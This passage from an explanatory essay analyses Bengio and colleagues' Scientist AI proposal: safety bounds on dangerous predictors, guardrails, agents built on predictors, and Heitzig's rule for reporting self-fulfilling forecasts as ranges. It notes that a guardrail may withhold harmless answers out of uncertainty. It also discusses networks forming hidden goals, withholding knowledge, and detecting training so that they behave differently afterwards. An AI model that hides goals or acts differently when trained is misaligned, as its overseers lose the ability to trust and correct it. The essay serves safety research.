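Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration. The number is so tiny because the illustration assumes independence, which the theorem does not. A predictor that had never learned how dependence on a chatbot builds up could misjudge all 10,000 replies because of that one gap. If one predictor in 100 had the gap, the share would be 1%. Such a predictor would count as dangerous under the theorem if the dataset contained enough evidence to fill the gap. Otherwise, the ideal posterior would have the same gap, and the harm wouldn't count at all, because the theorem uses the posterior to measure risk.

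An appendix derives a more detailed bound, in which dangerous predictors become exponentially rarer as the number of possible questions grows. The derivation requires assuming that harmful patterns of error are exponentially rare to begin with. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this rarity could disappear if the harmful errors hardly affected the training error. The design therefore requires training to give significant weight to questions about safety.

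C should be small because consequence-invariant training provides no signal favoring dangerous predictors. Such predictors could still become more common by accident, for example if the quickest way to reduce error also tended to produce networks that understate certain risks.

Neither factor can be calculated in practice. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors among trained networks. Finding many in one band would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. Searching random networks would be of little use, because hardly any have an error as low as a trained network's.

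A simpler result doesn't depend on the argument about C. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the ideal posterior and becomes as safe as a guardrail based on it. This doesn't rule out a dangerous predictor earlier in training, and developers always stop training before the predictor reaches the ideal posterior.

### Hidden goals and hidden knowledge

The network might develop a goal that its training never rewarded. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that neither the random network at the start of training nor the posterior it is trained to match has coherent goals, so the danger is that one develops partway through. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal could do serious harm only by producing coordinated errors, which the bound already covers whatever their cause. That is a fair reply, but it means the protection against hidden goals is only as strong as the argument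 that R and C are small.

A related worry is that the network may contain information that its answers don't reveal. A guardrail might report a 1% risk for a plan that the network represented internally as an attack. The Explainer is the main defence, because it has to put its reasons into words and those reasons affect the final probability. A false but plausible explanation would tend to conflict with the predictor's other answers, which raises the training error.

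Bengio and colleagues concede that this does not reach knowledge the network can't put into words. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argued that such a system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. Withheld knowledge matters a great deal if the system then reports a low risk, but less if it reports high uncertainty, because a cautious guardrail would block the plan.

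### Misuse and agents built on top

The safety bound does not cover deliberate misuse, such as a poisoner using an honest predictor to plan a crime. Fornasiere and colleagues say that access will need restrictions. They suggest that a public version could limit users to factual questions and forbid questions about how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. Another copy of the system would filter out questions whose answers were likely to cause harm.

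The predictor would also be easy to turn into an agent. A few lines of code could list a thousand trades, ask the predictor how much each would earn, and place the best one. The predictions would still be honest, but the whole system would pursue profit, much as Karnofsky's tool becomes an agent once a programmer changes its second step. Bengio and colleagues answer that the goal would at least be visible in the code, where people can check it, instead of hidden in a network. They don't claim that the resulting agent would be safe. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) confirms that the safety case doesn't cover agents built on the predictor, though LawZero is now researching them.

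*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the programme's proponents have not thought through the consequences of success and that it would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. This is a stronger objection to the plan than to the predictor. If the predictor worked, companies would have strong commercial reasons to build agents around it, and the theorem would not cover most of the systems in use.

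### Selection after release

The rule against choosing versions by their results applies to the developer but not to its customers. A fund that keeps whichever forecaster had the best year may be keeping one whose forecasts moved prices, and other firms may then copy it. Forecasters would then be selected by their consequences again, as in Krueger and colleagues' outer loop, even though every firm had followed the rules. Scaffolds could be selected this way as well as networks, because a scaffold that tends to pick forecasts traders will act on would have a better record.

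Bengio and colleagues say that a developer must not let results after release influence which predictors it chooses in future. This rule covers a single careful organisation. They also discuss competition, but in the sense that more active systems might drive out a predictor. They reply that scaffolds can search, run experiments and use tools while the predictor stays neutral. But the bound applies to a single predictor, and they leave interactions between several predictors to future work.

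### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero has not yet reported results from a trained Scientist AI predictor. The July 2026 paper contains no experiments but proposes some, such as testing whether a predictor gives the same answer to paraphrases of a question and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X". According to Be Giant, LawZero planned as of November 2026 to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The predictor would first be used to monitor other companies' AI systems and block actions that look too risky.

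The experimental study on LawZero's research page tested existing language models, not the Scientist AI design. When researchers disturbed the internal processing of one sentence, models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could identify which sentence it was, often with perfect accuracy. Some kinds of disturbance occur mainly in training, so a model might be able to detect when it is being trained. This matters for hidden goals because a model that detected training could behave differently afterwards.

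### Choosing among answers that would all come true

Even with a perfect predictor, the scaffold must choose which forecast to release if several would come true. For the bank, it could release 10%, 60% or 90%. Bengio and colleagues require it to choose by an explicit rule that people can audit, and they allow the rule to favor the answer with the lowest predicted harm. Under that preference, the scaffold would release 10% if the designers had listed bank failures as a harm.

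This is steering as defined here, because the scaffold picks the forecast for its effect on depositors. It steers openly, by a rule people wrote down, and most depositors would probably approve. Fornasiere and colleagues had suggested the opposite, choosing an answer without regard to its consequences, for example by picking the one that commits to the least about the future.

A harm rule also gives no guidance when none of the outcomes is on the list of harms. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. If the system gave no answer, the chance would be 40%. If it announced 10%, 80% or 90%, the actual chance would match the announcement, though 80% is fragile because announcing slightly less would make the actual chance lower than the number announced.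 The system's choice of number therefore affects whether her startup succeeds.

### Reporting a range fixed by rule

Heitzig's solution is to report a range determined by a fixed rule. The rule must do more than check that the range contains the value that results from announcing it. Both 10% alone and 90% alone pass that check, so the system would still have to choose between them, and "between 0 and 100%" always passes but is useless.

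The actual rule is stricter. Let f(C) be the chance of success after the system announces the set of numbers C. The set is acceptable if

C = {f(C′) for every part C′ of C, including the empty part}.

The empty part stands for no answer and gives the 40% baseline. The founder can therefore act on any part of the answer, and the resulting chance will still be one of the numbers she was given. Each number in the set must also be the chance that would result from some part of it. When answers have to be unbroken intervals, the rule fills in the gaps between these numbers.

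The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest acceptable set exists, and the system reports that set. This set is easy to calculate if three conditions hold. First, raising a single announced number never lowers the chance of success. Second, small changes in that number never cause jumps. Third, announcing a range never produces a result outside the results of announcing the individual numbers in it, which Heitzig calls *no overshoot*.

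The calculation then starts from the baseline and repeatedly works out what the chance would become if the system announced the latest number. With Heitzig's formula for the founder's reaction, announcing 40% lowers the chance to 31%, announcing 31% lowers it to 23%, and the next two results are 17% and 14%. The numbers approach 10%, so the system reports a range of 10% to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90% because this process never reaches them.

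Heitzig also offers an even-handed version, which is the smallest acceptable set that includes the baseline and every self-fulfilling answer. For the startup, this set is 10% to 90%.

In the bank example, the chance of a run is 20% if the newspaper prints nothing, and the first rule gives a range of 10% to 20%. If depositors meet the no-overshoot condition, the true chance after the newspaper prints this range is between 10% and 15.8%, so the range stays correct. The counterfactual oracle's forecast of 20%, by contrast, would be too high once people had read it.

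This approach fits the division between predictor and scaffold. The network estimates what would follow each possible announcement, and a fixed search finds the range. Developers can score the network's individual estimates with a proper scoring rule, which avoids the difficulty of scoring a range. But they can observe only what follows the announcement the system makes, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate well what would follow the others.

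### What a wide range costs the reader

Suppose an investor would get back $3 for every $1 if the startup succeeded and nothing if it failed. Investing is profitable on average if the chance of success is above one third. The investor can't tell from a range of 10% to 40% whether to invest, even though the chance would be at most 31% once anyone acted on the answer. The range extends to 40% only because it also covers readers who ignore it. A range of 10% to 90% is even less help. The investor would have to pick a number without the system's advice, and if enough investors picked 90%, their investments would make that number correct.

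The two rules can also lead to different outcomes. In Heitzig's numerical example, a wide range unsettles the founder and pulls her chance of success towards 40%, which breaks the no-overshoot condition. If the system may report any set of numbers, the smallest acceptable set then contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%. If it must report an interval, the answer is still 10% to 40%. By the same formula, the startup has about a 22% chance of success if the system announces 10% to 40%, and about a 41% chance if it announces 10% to 90%. Neither rule lets the system favour an outcome for this founder, but the person who chooses the rule changes her chance of success by a factor of nearly two.

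The baseline, which estimates what would happen without an answer, matters in a similar way. A baseline of 79% gives a range of 10% to 79%, and a baseline of 81% gives 81% to 90%. A small error in the baseline can therefore turn a discouraging report into a very encouraging one.

Wide ranges are also harder to check against outcomes. If a system gives a thousand startups a 10% to 90% chance of success, nearly any overall success rate is consistent with its forecasts, so customers can't easily tell a careful system from one that has learned little.

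Heitzig suggests using ranges in the guardrail as well, and judging an answer by the upper end of its estimated risk. If the estimated risk of releasing an answer were 0.5% to 4% and the limit were 1%, the scaffold could withhold the answer or refer it to a person. Someone asking a harmless question would then get no answer, or have to wait, because the system was unsure how people would react.
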